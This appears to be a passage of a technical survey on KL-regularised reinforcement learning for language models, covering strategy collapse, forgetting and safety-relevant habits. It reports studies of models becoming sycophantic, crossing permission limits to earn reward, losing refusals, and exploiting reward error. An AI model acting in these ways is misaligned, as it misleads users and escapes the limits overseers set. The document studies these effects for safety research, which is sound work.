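NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already write long chains of reasoning. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, science, code, logic puzzles and instruction following. Mathematics and science answers were graded as right or wrong, while answers in the other three domains could earn partial credit.

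The developers used GRPO with K3 in the loss, $\beta = 0.0001$ and a high sampling temperature of 1.2. From DAPO they took a looser upper clip and the practice of skipping prompts on which all samples succeed or all fail. They stopped and changed the recipe whenever progress on a validation set faltered:

| Run | Change at the start | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four domains, responses of up to 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
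| 2 | Reset of reference and optimizer | Scores rose again, with response length steady |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Responses suddenly grew longer, because the model repeated answers and did not stop |
| 4–5 | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Responses became slightly shorter, and gains leveled off |
| 6–7 | 32 samples per prompt instead of 16, and two more resets | Scores and response lengths rose again |
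| 8 | Responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and 16 samples again | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Run 2 comes closest to a test of the reset, because the data and settings stayed the same. When the developers extended Run 1 without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After the reset, scores kept improving. But each hard reset also cleared the memory of the optimizer, AdamW, which scales every update using a running estimate of gradient size. A single spike in the gradient can shrink updates for a long time, so clearing that memory might have restored progress even without a new reference. The later resets also coincided with an increase in samples per prompt. The controlled comparisons of resets are better evidence of the reference's effect.

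The developers blame a KL term that comes to dominate the loss, but a term can dominate the loss without dominating the gradient. GRPO's advantages average to zero within each group, so the reward part of the logged loss stays near zero even when the reward is driving training. At this $\beta$, the K3-in-loss gradient on a sampled token matches the gradient from an advantage of 1 only when the token is about 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference. A few such tokens could produce both the sudden KL spikes that the developers saw and some very large gradients. A reset would remove both, since it returns every ratio to 1.

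The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. (A later passage of the report gives slightly higher figures for three of these.) Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of the requested tags and so failed even simple arithmetic tasks. On the harder puzzle categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

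The exact step cannot explain the stalls. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, $\beta$ was so small that the first run's target was already almost perfect success on right-or-wrong problems, so the resets cannot have helped by moving that target. The developers did not track solution methods, so we can't tell from this run whether right answers kept their proportions.

One of their side experiments bears on variety. With no penalty, the entropy of GRPO's output dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A penalty of only 0.0001 reduced the drop, as did DAPO's looser clip and an adaptive entropy bonus. The penalty's effect agrees in direction with the exact theory, in which only a penalty can restore a right answer that training has made rare. It is still surprising that such a weak penalty had a visible effect so early.

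### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report that the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models on test problems rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They saw this with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and also with GRPO plus either a KL penalty or a Jensen–Shannon (JS) penalty. The JS divergence averages the KL from each of two policies to their equal mixture, and it never exceeds $\log 2$.

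They attribute the drop to the loss of solution strategies, which they define by how responses interact in training. Let $U_i = \nabla_\theta \log\pi(y_i)$ be the direction in weight space that makes response $i$ more likely. An update on response $j$ with advantage $A_j$ and learning rate $a$ changes the log-probability of response $i$ by about

$$a\,A_j\,K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = U_i \cdot U_j.$$

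If $K_{ij}$ is positive, rewarding one response also promotes the other. Two responses belong to the same strategy if they promote each other and have nearly the same coupling to all the other responses. To check whether a human reader would find these groups meaningful, Huang, Xu and Li had DeepSeek-V4-Pro label the solution methods in correct answers to MATH problems. Pairs of answers that used the same method had much stronger coupling than pairs that used different methods, so Huang, Xu and Li treat methods as a practical stand-in for strategies.

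Computing $K_{ij}$ throughout a run would be too expensive. They monitor a cheaper quantity instead, the Mirrored Entanglement Index, which uses gradients $v_i$ with respect to the model's output logits:

$$\mathrm{MEI} = \frac{\|\sum_i v_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}.$$

The index is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals the number of samples when they are identical. Measurements on models before reinforcement learning gave an alarm threshold of 1.013. With 16 samples and gradients of equal length, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity of only 0.0009. In a GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early and surged just before accuracy fell, so the surge is a more useful warning than the crossing. The supporting proof shows that similar logit gradients imply similar weight gradients, but the converse need not hold, and a strategy collapse could in principle leave the index low.

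### Whether a fixed penalty can prevent concentration

Huang, Xu and Li prove that a fixed KL or JS penalty does not always prevent concentration on a single strategy. They treat each strategy as one option with a fixed reward $R$, and choose the strategies' shares $\nu$ to maximize $\mathbb{E}_\nu[R] - \beta D(\nu, \nu_{\text{ref}})$. The best strategy's share gets arbitrarily close to 1 if its reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough margin relative to $\beta$.

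For reverse KL, this is the formula for the exact step, with strategies in place of responses. Suppose four strategies have equal base shares and three tie for second place. For the best one to reach a 99% share, its lead in reward must be about $5.7\beta$ under reverse KL, $75\beta$ under forward KL and $2.1\beta$ under JS. The sufficient condition in the proof for JS is a lead of $69\beta$, far more than needed. At the usual small values of $\beta$, tiny leads are enough under all three penalties. The theorem is therefore correct for the problem as stated, and the remaining question is whether equally valid strategies really have different rewards.

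A checker gives every right answer the same reward, so two strategies that always succeed would tie. Huang, Xu and Li rule out ties by arguing that a strategy's reward is an average over many responses, and that two such averages are almost never exactly equal. But the theorem requires a lead that is large compared with $\beta$, and ruling out exact ties does not guarantee one.

They also assume that the mix of responses within each strategy stays fixed, so a strategy that often fails cannot improve. In the earlier example, algebra and geometry each start half of all solutions and succeed 50% and 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the strategy formula multiplies the odds of geometry against algebra by $e^{-0.4/0.05} = e^{-8}$, which leaves geometry at 0.03% of solutions. The exact step over complete responses leaves geometry at 17%, because it removes the failed geometry solutions and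 keeps the successful ones. The strategy formula could still describe the early part of a run, when a model changes its choice of method faster than it learns to carry out each method.

In this account, unlike in the exact step, a strategy's growth depends on its coupling to responses on all the training problems. A correct but specialized method can therefore become less likely relative to one that also works on other problems. Shared weights could plausibly break the equal-reward rule in this way, even with a perfect checker.

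### Problems with the explanation of the collapse

A model that solves each problem by one reliable method can score perfectly, so concentration alone would not lower accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li therefore rely on two further theorems. According to the first, training with GRPO, DAPO or GSPO soon puts nearly all probability on one strategy per problem, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%. The second gives the minimum number of usable strategies needed for a given accuracy. They conclude that training eventually leaves the model with too few strategies to maintain its accuracy, which must then fall.

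The conflict does not arise at realistic values. The minimum applies to the whole test set and counts strategies for different problems separately. With 30 AIME problems, four initial strategies for each and an accuracy of 43%, the minimum is about 6 strategies in total, while a model that has kept only one strategy per problem still has 30.

The proofs are also inconsistent about how fast probabilities can change. In proving the second theorem, Huang, Xu and Li bound the change in any response's log-probability by roughly the learning rate times the response length. With their learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and limits of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, this bound is less than 0.01. Yet the first theorem allows a strategy's probability to rise from a quarter to nearly one within the same stretch of training, an increase of about 1.4 in log-probability.

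The collapses do not depend on these proofs. Exact steps never lower accuracy on the training problems, so the collapses contradict the exact path if that accuracy also fell. A drop on test problems alone could come from how the network generalizes to new prompts. Some of the drop may come from responses that never finish, as in NVIDIA's Run 3. Huang, Xu and Li cap the length of answers in testing, and they list endless, repetitive reasoning among the faults of ordinary training. They also do not report the $\beta$ of their KL and JS runs, so we cannot tell from those runs whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the collapse.

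### Keeping several strategies alive

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests four methods for each problem, and the model samples a separate group of responses for each suggestion. A regularizer then balances the growth of the strategies. For strategy $i$, let $d_i$ be the average log-probability of its correct responses under the current policy minus the average under the base model. The penalty is

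$$\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(d_1, \ldots, d_m)\big), \qquad \mu = 10^{-5}.$$

It is zero when all the $d_i$ are equal, that is, when correct responses from every strategy have gained the same average log-probability since the base model, as the equal-reward rule requires. Mesh Learning can therefore be seen as a correction that pulls gradient training back toward the exact path, whether or not the theory behind it holds.

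The results are encouraging. Accuracies are averages over four attempts per problem, and the table compares Mesh Learning with the best of the five ordinary recipes on each test:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, best other | Qwen2.5-7B, Mesh | Qwen3-4B, best other | Qwen3-4B, Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| MATH-500 | 71.8% | 73.4% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
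| GPQA (science) | 34.3% | 36.7% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

On Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the gains over GRPO and DAPO ranged from 3.3 to 11.5 points. The advantage was largest with many attempts. Within 128 attempts, Qwen3-4B gained 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025. Suggesting methods without the regularizer brought little or no improvement, so the balancing seems essential.

Still, Mesh Learning does not completely restore the exact path. In ten attempts at one problem about a geometric sequence, the trained model simplified powers three times and multiplied the numbers out seven times. Responses using the same method were more than 95% similar, so the model kept both methods but lost most of the variety in how it wrote them.

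### Recipes without a penalty

Many developers have dropped the penalty. According to *Scaling Up RL*, DAPO's developers and others argue that a policy naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns long chains of reasoning. NVIDIA's developers reply that this argument mostly applies to runs that start from a purely pretrained model. Their own starting model already reasoned coherently, and they found that a small penalty helped with stability and variety.

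Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the shift as of 2026. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. (The squared loss reported for Kimi K2 does compare the policy with the one that generated the batch, so the description fits if "reference" means a fixed earlier model.) Lambert also argues that a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, which weakens the original reason for the penalty.

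The clearest measurement comes from TMax, a recipe by Lambert and colleagues for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty ($\beta = 0$). Instability increased in tasks with more than 10 assistant turns and was absent below 5. Lambert's team attributes the instability to drift from the policy that generated the samples, not from the starting model. This drift can arise because an agent may begin a task under one version of the weights and finish it under another, and because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

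Newer methods therefore limit the current policy's distance from the sampling policy. DPPO estimates this distance and ignores tokens where it is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use similar filters. In the two-anchor formula, these methods correspond roughly to $\alpha = 0$, so the total exponent has no limit. In the exact theory, this poses no danger for right-or-wrong rewards, where the KL ceiling still applies.

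Huang, Xu and Li also used separate software for sampling and training, so the same mismatch could have contributed to their collapses. But their tasks took a single turn, and Lambert's team saw no instability on single-turn tasks.

Lambert presents one run without a penalty as a healthy example. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained for about a million episodes directly after pretraining. If an episode is one response, that is about a fifth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated. The reward climbed steadily, while the KL to the starting model rose and then wandered. The KL ceiling would explain a rise that levels off, but not the wandering, because KL only increases along the exact path. Changes in the prompts from batch to batch could cause some of the wandering, but without success rates for each prompt, we can't tell from the curve whether the ceiling limited the KL. TMax got a lower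 reward with a small penalty, which is the direction the exact step predicts, but a $\beta$ that is small compared with the gap between success and failure should barely reduce the reward at the optimum. The penalty more likely slowed training.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If the base model catches up with the trained model at large $k$, training mainly reduced the number of samples needed to get a right answer.

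According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the base model eventually overtakes the trained one as $k$ grows. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found no such reversal on average, but no improvement either. Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models tested on AIME and MATH problems, ordinary training changed the mean pass@256 by −0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

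They blame the problems on which every sample fails, because these give the model no gradient to learn from. They first identify these problems by drawing 256 samples for each. They then fine-tune the model on a stronger teacher's worked solutions to 10 problems that the model rarely solves and 10 that are slightly too hard for it, before returning to reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this curriculum, mean pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. This gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found.

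The best recent evidence for new abilities is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. The model solved 85.7% of the test problems within 256 samples before reinforcement learning and 96.3% afterward. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed 1 that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems with 8 samples than the starting model did with 256. The gap between the two models narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

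The exact step is compatible with this result. A model that solves a problem once in 500 samples on average has a 60% chance of failing to solve it in 256. At $\beta = 0.05$, the exact step would raise even a one-in-a-million success rate to 99.8%. A large gain in pass@256 therefore does not prove that a solution had zero probability before training. *AuXSpec* also sampled both models with a setting that discards the least likely tokens, which can hide rare solutions completely.

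The exact step cannot produce the reversal that Yue and colleagues found on a training prompt. If the success rate $q$ never falls, neither does the chance of success within $k$ samples, $1-(1-q)^k$, for any $k$. If a base model overtakes its trained successor on training problems, that is therefore evidence that training departed from the exact path. On new problems, the change may come from generalization instead. In practice, finding rare solutions is also much harder than the formula suggests. With 16 samples and a success rate of one in a million, a right answer appears in about one batch in 60,000. Progress on such a problem has to come mostly from training on easier ones, which updates the same weights.

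### Which choices carry the gain

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gain from RL within individual responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to reproduce the gain by changing only how the base model generates text.

Their first attempt raised the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, which makes likely responses even more likely. This raised scores by 2 to 4 points on the easier MATH-500 set but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The result is evidence against the idea that training only sharpens the base distribution, although their sampler also left more responses without a final answer. It isn't evidence against the exact step, which reweights responses by reward. If two right answers have odds of 15 to 1, the fourth power changes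 the odds to about 50,000 to 1, while the exact step leaves them unchanged.

A second method generated text with the base model but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. This concentration in a few decisions agrees with the exact step. For right-or-wrong rewards and a small $\beta$, that step multiplies each token's probability by the base model's success rate after that token, then rescales. It changes nothing where all the likely tokens lead to equal success.

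The trained model consistently opens with "Alright", while the base model begins in many different ways. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the full gain from training. By the same rule, the exact step should multiply the frequency of this opening by about $13.2/10.0 = 1.32$. If 1% of the base model's responses begin that way, about 1.3% should do so after training. The ratio varies between problems, and these were not the training problems, but no reasonable variation would make nearly every response open this way.

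Huang, Xu and Li's strategy formula comes closer. If "Alright" kept a lead of 3.2 points in average success, an exponent of about 285 would take it from 1% to 99%. Gradient training seems to have rewarded the opening for its average effect much more than the equal-reward rule allows.

The substitutions also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Their accuracy on a single attempt was only slightly lower, but they required running both models for every token. A random mixture of complete responses with the same single-attempt accuracy solved only 61.45%. The trained model had therefore lost solutions that it did not need to lose to reach its accuracy, as expected if training had also changed the proportions among right answers.

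## Testing which dispositions survived

A trained model can score higher while losing solution methods, picking up verbal habits or refusing fewer harmful requests. A developer can't tell from the reward or the KL divergence which of these has happened, so they have to count how often each behavior occurs. They can then compare the counts with what the survival rules predict.

### Forecasting and counting

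The test needs a list of dispositions and a rule for detecting each one, both fixed before training. The rule can be, for example, a program or a written instruction for a judge model. Someone who only looks for differences afterward will find some by chance.

Next, sample from the base model on two sets of prompts, one from the training data and one unrelated to it. For each response to a training prompt, record the reward $r_i$ and whether the response shows the disposition ($f_i = 1$) or not ($f_i = 0$). An exact step with total exponent $s$ should then give the disposition a frequency of about

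$$\hat f_s = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, e^{s r_i}}{\sum_i e^{s r_i}}.$$

At large $s$, a few top-scoring samples dominate both sums, making the estimate unreliable. For right-or-wrong rewards, it is better to use a checkpoint's actual success rate $q$ on each prompt. If a fraction $f_R$ of the base model's right answers and $f_W$ of its wrong ones show the disposition, the forecast for that prompt is $q f_R + (1-q) f_W$, even if training stopped far short of its optimum. The exact step would leave behavior on the unrelated prompts unchanged, so any change there comes from the shared weights.

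An evaluator can repeat the count at each checkpoint with the same prompts and sampling settings, keeping right and wrong answers separate. In the four-response example, formal answers always make up 25% of right answers on the exact path, but only 3% under ordinary gradient ascent at a success rate of 93%. Such a drop shows that training has changed the proportions among equally rewarded answers. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model, so the evaluator can compare responses whose scores fall within the same narrow band. At $\beta = 0.05$, an exact step changes the odds between two responses in a band of width 0.01 by a factor of at most 1.22.

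If the base model succeeds 20% of the time, a thousand samples contain about 200 right answers. That is enough to measure a behavior that appears in 25% of those answers with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Rare behaviors require far more samples. If a behavior never appears in 3,000 samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 0.1%.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the KL penalty by training with and without it from the same base model, using several seeds, and comparing checkpoints that have the same success rate. Comparing them after equal numbers of updates would confuse the penalty's effect with that of slower training.

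### Forecasting sycophancy from the reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, made this kind of forecast for a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user, then scored the responses with public reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

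They checked the forecast by sampling $N$ responses per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and keeping the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts where agreement scored higher on average and fell on the others. A related model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned one. They did not vary $\beta$, so the results support the predicted direction but do not test the predicted size. The separate instructions may also have produced differences in tone, and the reward models may have scored an encouraging tone instead of agreement.

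The gap in average reward gives the right direction of change only for a short step. Shapira and colleagues prove that the full change in a behavior $f$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(f, e^{sr})/\mathbb{E}[e^{sr}]$, with both taken under the base model, and rare high rewards can reverse its sign. Suppose half of the base model's responses agree with the user, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. Agreement rises to 55% at $s = 0.5$, returns to 50% by $s = 0.93$, and falls to 15% at $s = 2$. A developer who measured only the average gap would wrongly expect a long run to increase sycophancy.

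They also derive a correction that stops the increase. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting responses. When $m_1 > m_0$, subtracting $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every agreeing response keeps agreement at its base frequency and changes the exact step as little as possible. They did not test the correction in training. It requires a detector of agreement that stays accurate while the model trains against it, and it does not remove the base model's existing sycophancy.

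### Forgetting on other tasks

Most tests on unrelated prompts measure benchmark scores. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in the language model's scores on six language benchmarks and in the robot model's scores on opening and closing drawers.

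They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between accuracy on the new task and scores on old tasks. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task and left the old scores nearly unchanged. SFT lowered the old scores whenever it reached similar accuracy on the new task, and they fell most after training on mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they built an experiment small enough to run to convergence under many settings. It gave them about 500 models per method to compare, including checkpoints saved during training. A three-layer network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in the forward KL on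 the digit task explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, whichever method produced the model. Reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language model experiments, the curve in forward KL explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested this explanation directly on the digit task. For each picture, they calculated the distribution over labels closest to the base model's among those that give only correct labels. SFT on labels drawn from this oracle distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The oracle distribution is the base model's distribution restricted to correct labels, which is also the limit of the exact step under right-or-wrong rewards. The experiment is therefore good evidence, in a toy setting, that reaching the exact target would preserve more than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

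They prove that policy gradients converge to this same closest policy. The proof assumes that each iteration fits the reweighted policy almost completely before drawing new samples, whereas an ordinary policy gradient takes one small step. In the four-response example, ordinary gradient ascent ends with only casual right answers instead of the base model's mixture. The theorem therefore applies to the idealized procedure, and real training only tends toward the closest policy.

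### On-policy data and the penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and they tested whether the KL penalty is responsible. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The drop in the table is the average fall in accuracy on the tasks outside training, which included mathematics and two safety datasets, so a negative drop means that accuracy rose.

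| Model and training task | SFT gain / drop | REINFORCE gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
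| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

These experiments ran GRPO with a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$. Removing the penalty made little difference to gains or drops, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute GRPO's retention to on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model as it trains. SFT on responses sampled once from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but fresh samples at the start of each epoch mostly prevented it. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion from chemistry runs, where imitating only the model's own correct answers retained about as much as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT.

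The comparison of $\beta = 0.05$ with $\beta = 0$ is a weak test of the penalty, though. With right-or-wrong rewards, an exact step at 0.05 multiplies the odds of success by $e^{20}$, so both runs have nearly the same target. The penalty might matter more if it were stronger or if the reward were learned.

The two papers disagree about how well KL predicts forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' data, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52. GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in all six cases they list for their two smallest models. But in four of those six, the SFT variant with the larger KL forgot less than the other SFT variant. The scale of KL also differed greatly between tasks. GRPO moved the 1-billion-parameter Llama by 71 nats on Countdown without any average drop, while SFT on its own initial responses moved the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen by just 3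 nats on MMLU and lowered its performance elsewhere by 14 points. KL on the new task can therefore help compare runs on the same task, but no single threshold marks a safe amount of drift.

On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting either. Chen and colleagues modeled fine-tuning with mixtures of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Minimizing reverse KL, as reinforcement learning does, left the old curve nearly intact when the new task was close to something the policy could already do. As they moved the new target further away, minimizing reverse KL also began to cause forgetting.

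### Little forgetting alongside lost variety

These results are consistent with the strategy collapse seen in long runs, because benchmarks score whether an answer is right, regardless of the method used to reach it. A model can stop using geometry on its training problems and still answer chemistry questions as well as before.

Losing a method also adds little to the reverse KL. In the four-response example, a policy that gives only right answers, in the base model's proportions, is at the KL ceiling of 1.61 nats. A policy that gives only casual right answers is $\log(1/0.15) = 1.90$ nats from the base model, so dropping every formal answer adds only 0.29 nats. Forward KL is infinite for both policies because neither gives the wrong answers that the base model gives, so it cannot distinguish between them.

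A test of which dispositions survived fine-tuning needs benchmarks on prompts unrelated to the training, and a count of the different methods the model uses in its correct answers to training prompts. For both sets of prompts, it is also useful to check whether the model gets at least one correct answer in many samples.

### Refusals, permissions and readable reasoning

Training prompts often don't elicit safety-relevant habits, so whether those habits survive depends on the shared weights. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models 1,418 harmful or controversial prompts before and after training on mathematics or code. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8 points. They conclude that training on checkable rewards maintains safety.

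The average hides differences between models. On the largest set of prompts, with 1,000 items, the rates of harmful answers were:

| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% (GRPO), 38.0% (REINFORCE++) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (maths), 14.9% (code) | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% and 50.3% |

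The improvement comes from a mathematics model that initially answered most harmful requests. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, which was already trained to refuse, became more harmful by about four standard errors. Developers most want to preserve the habits of models like this one. The two SFT models also learned from other datasets, so the method alone may not explain how much worse they did.

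Cho and colleagues give two theoretical guarantees. If safety and success are statistically independent across a model's ways of answering, the exact step leaves safety unchanged. This follows from the covariance rule and doesn't cover changes through shared weights. Without independence, they bound the change in the safety rate by the square root of the χ² divergence from the base model. For right-or-wrong rewards, that bound approaches $\sqrt{1/p-1}$ in the limit of exact steps, where $p$ is the base success rate. When $p$ is below 50%, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and so doesn't limit the change.

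The results are much worse when breaking a rule helps to earn the reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks in which a model has information about the limits of its permissions and can finish the work within them, but gains reward by crossing them. The base model completed 72.9% of attempts safely under restricted permission. Training on the task reward alone lowered this to 25.0%, while training that also penalized violations raised it to 91.7%. A positive covariance between violations and reward predicts the drop to 25.0%, and a developer could have estimated that covariance from the base model's samples.

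DeepSeek's developers reported that R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, although they trained it with a weak KL penalty. The closest thing to a measure of honesty in these comparisons is TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged its score with those of five other benchmarks.

None of these measurements isolates the penalty's effect on a single safety-relevant habit. Cho and colleagues trained their own models with $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.001 and had no run without a penalty. Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without one, but they averaged the results on the two safety datasets with those on the other tasks. These studies therefore leave open whether the penalty protects refusals, honesty or readable reasoning during ordinary capability training.

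### Bad habits that the anchor protects

The penalty discourages changes to the base model's bad habits as well as its good ones. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, a bad habit is part of the prior, so it remains if the reward provides no evidence against it.

An anchor also slows the removal of habits that the reward does punish. The clearest measurements come from *Safety Instincts* (2025), which trains models to resist harmful requests by rewarding answers the model is confident in. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the defense success rate was 99.7%, but the model lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding benchmark. With $\beta = 0.01$, the rate was only 93.6%. General abilities were best at $\beta = 0.005$, where the rate was 98.3%. The penalty preserved both useful skills and the willingness to comply with harmful requests.

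*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports the same conflict at a penalty strength of 10, where making bad outputs rarer lowered average return once the KL penalty was included. At strengths of 0.1 and 1, the results were essentially the same as without a penalty. The exact step predicts this pattern. If a bad output earns 1 less reward than the alternative, its odds fall by only 10% at a strength of 10, but by a factor of 22,000 at a strength of 0.1.

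### Why a small average KL is weak evidence of safety

Suppose a harmful behavior appears in a fraction $q$ of the base model's responses and training raises it to $a$. If nothing else changes, the reverse KL is

$$a\log\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}.$$

For a rise from 0.1% to 5%, the two terms are 0.196 and −0.048, so a fifty-fold increase gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. The exact step in the earlier example, which raised the success rate from 20% to 65%, gives 0.47 nats, three times as much.

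| Base frequency | KL to reach 1% | KL to reach 5% | KL to reach 50% | KL to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

Averaging KL over prompts hides even more of the change in behavior. If the behavior's probability rises from 0.1% to 100% on one prompt in a hundred and stays at 0.1% on the rest, the average KL is only 0.07 nats.

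Given a measured KL, the formula also puts an upper limit on how common a behavior can have become. If the KL is 0.5 nats, a behavior that appeared in 0.1% of the base model's responses could now appear in almost 13%. Counting how often the behavior appears in sampled responses is far more informative. If it now appears in 5% of responses, 100 samples have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one instance.

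### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit can permit bad outcomes even in principle. They consider a reward that is the sum of true quality and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, yet be no better than it in true quality.

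The proof uses the KL divergence from the base model needed to make rare outputs more common. Suppose a base response scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses gains at least about 10 in average reward, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gains the same 10 with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, the same construction requires about 10 nats, and raising the threshold doesn't reduce that.

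Heavy tails also undermine the exact step, because its normalizer is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the base model, which is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at any $\beta$. Real responses have limited length, so their rewards are bounded and the normalizer is finite, but a few extreme scores can still dominate the average.

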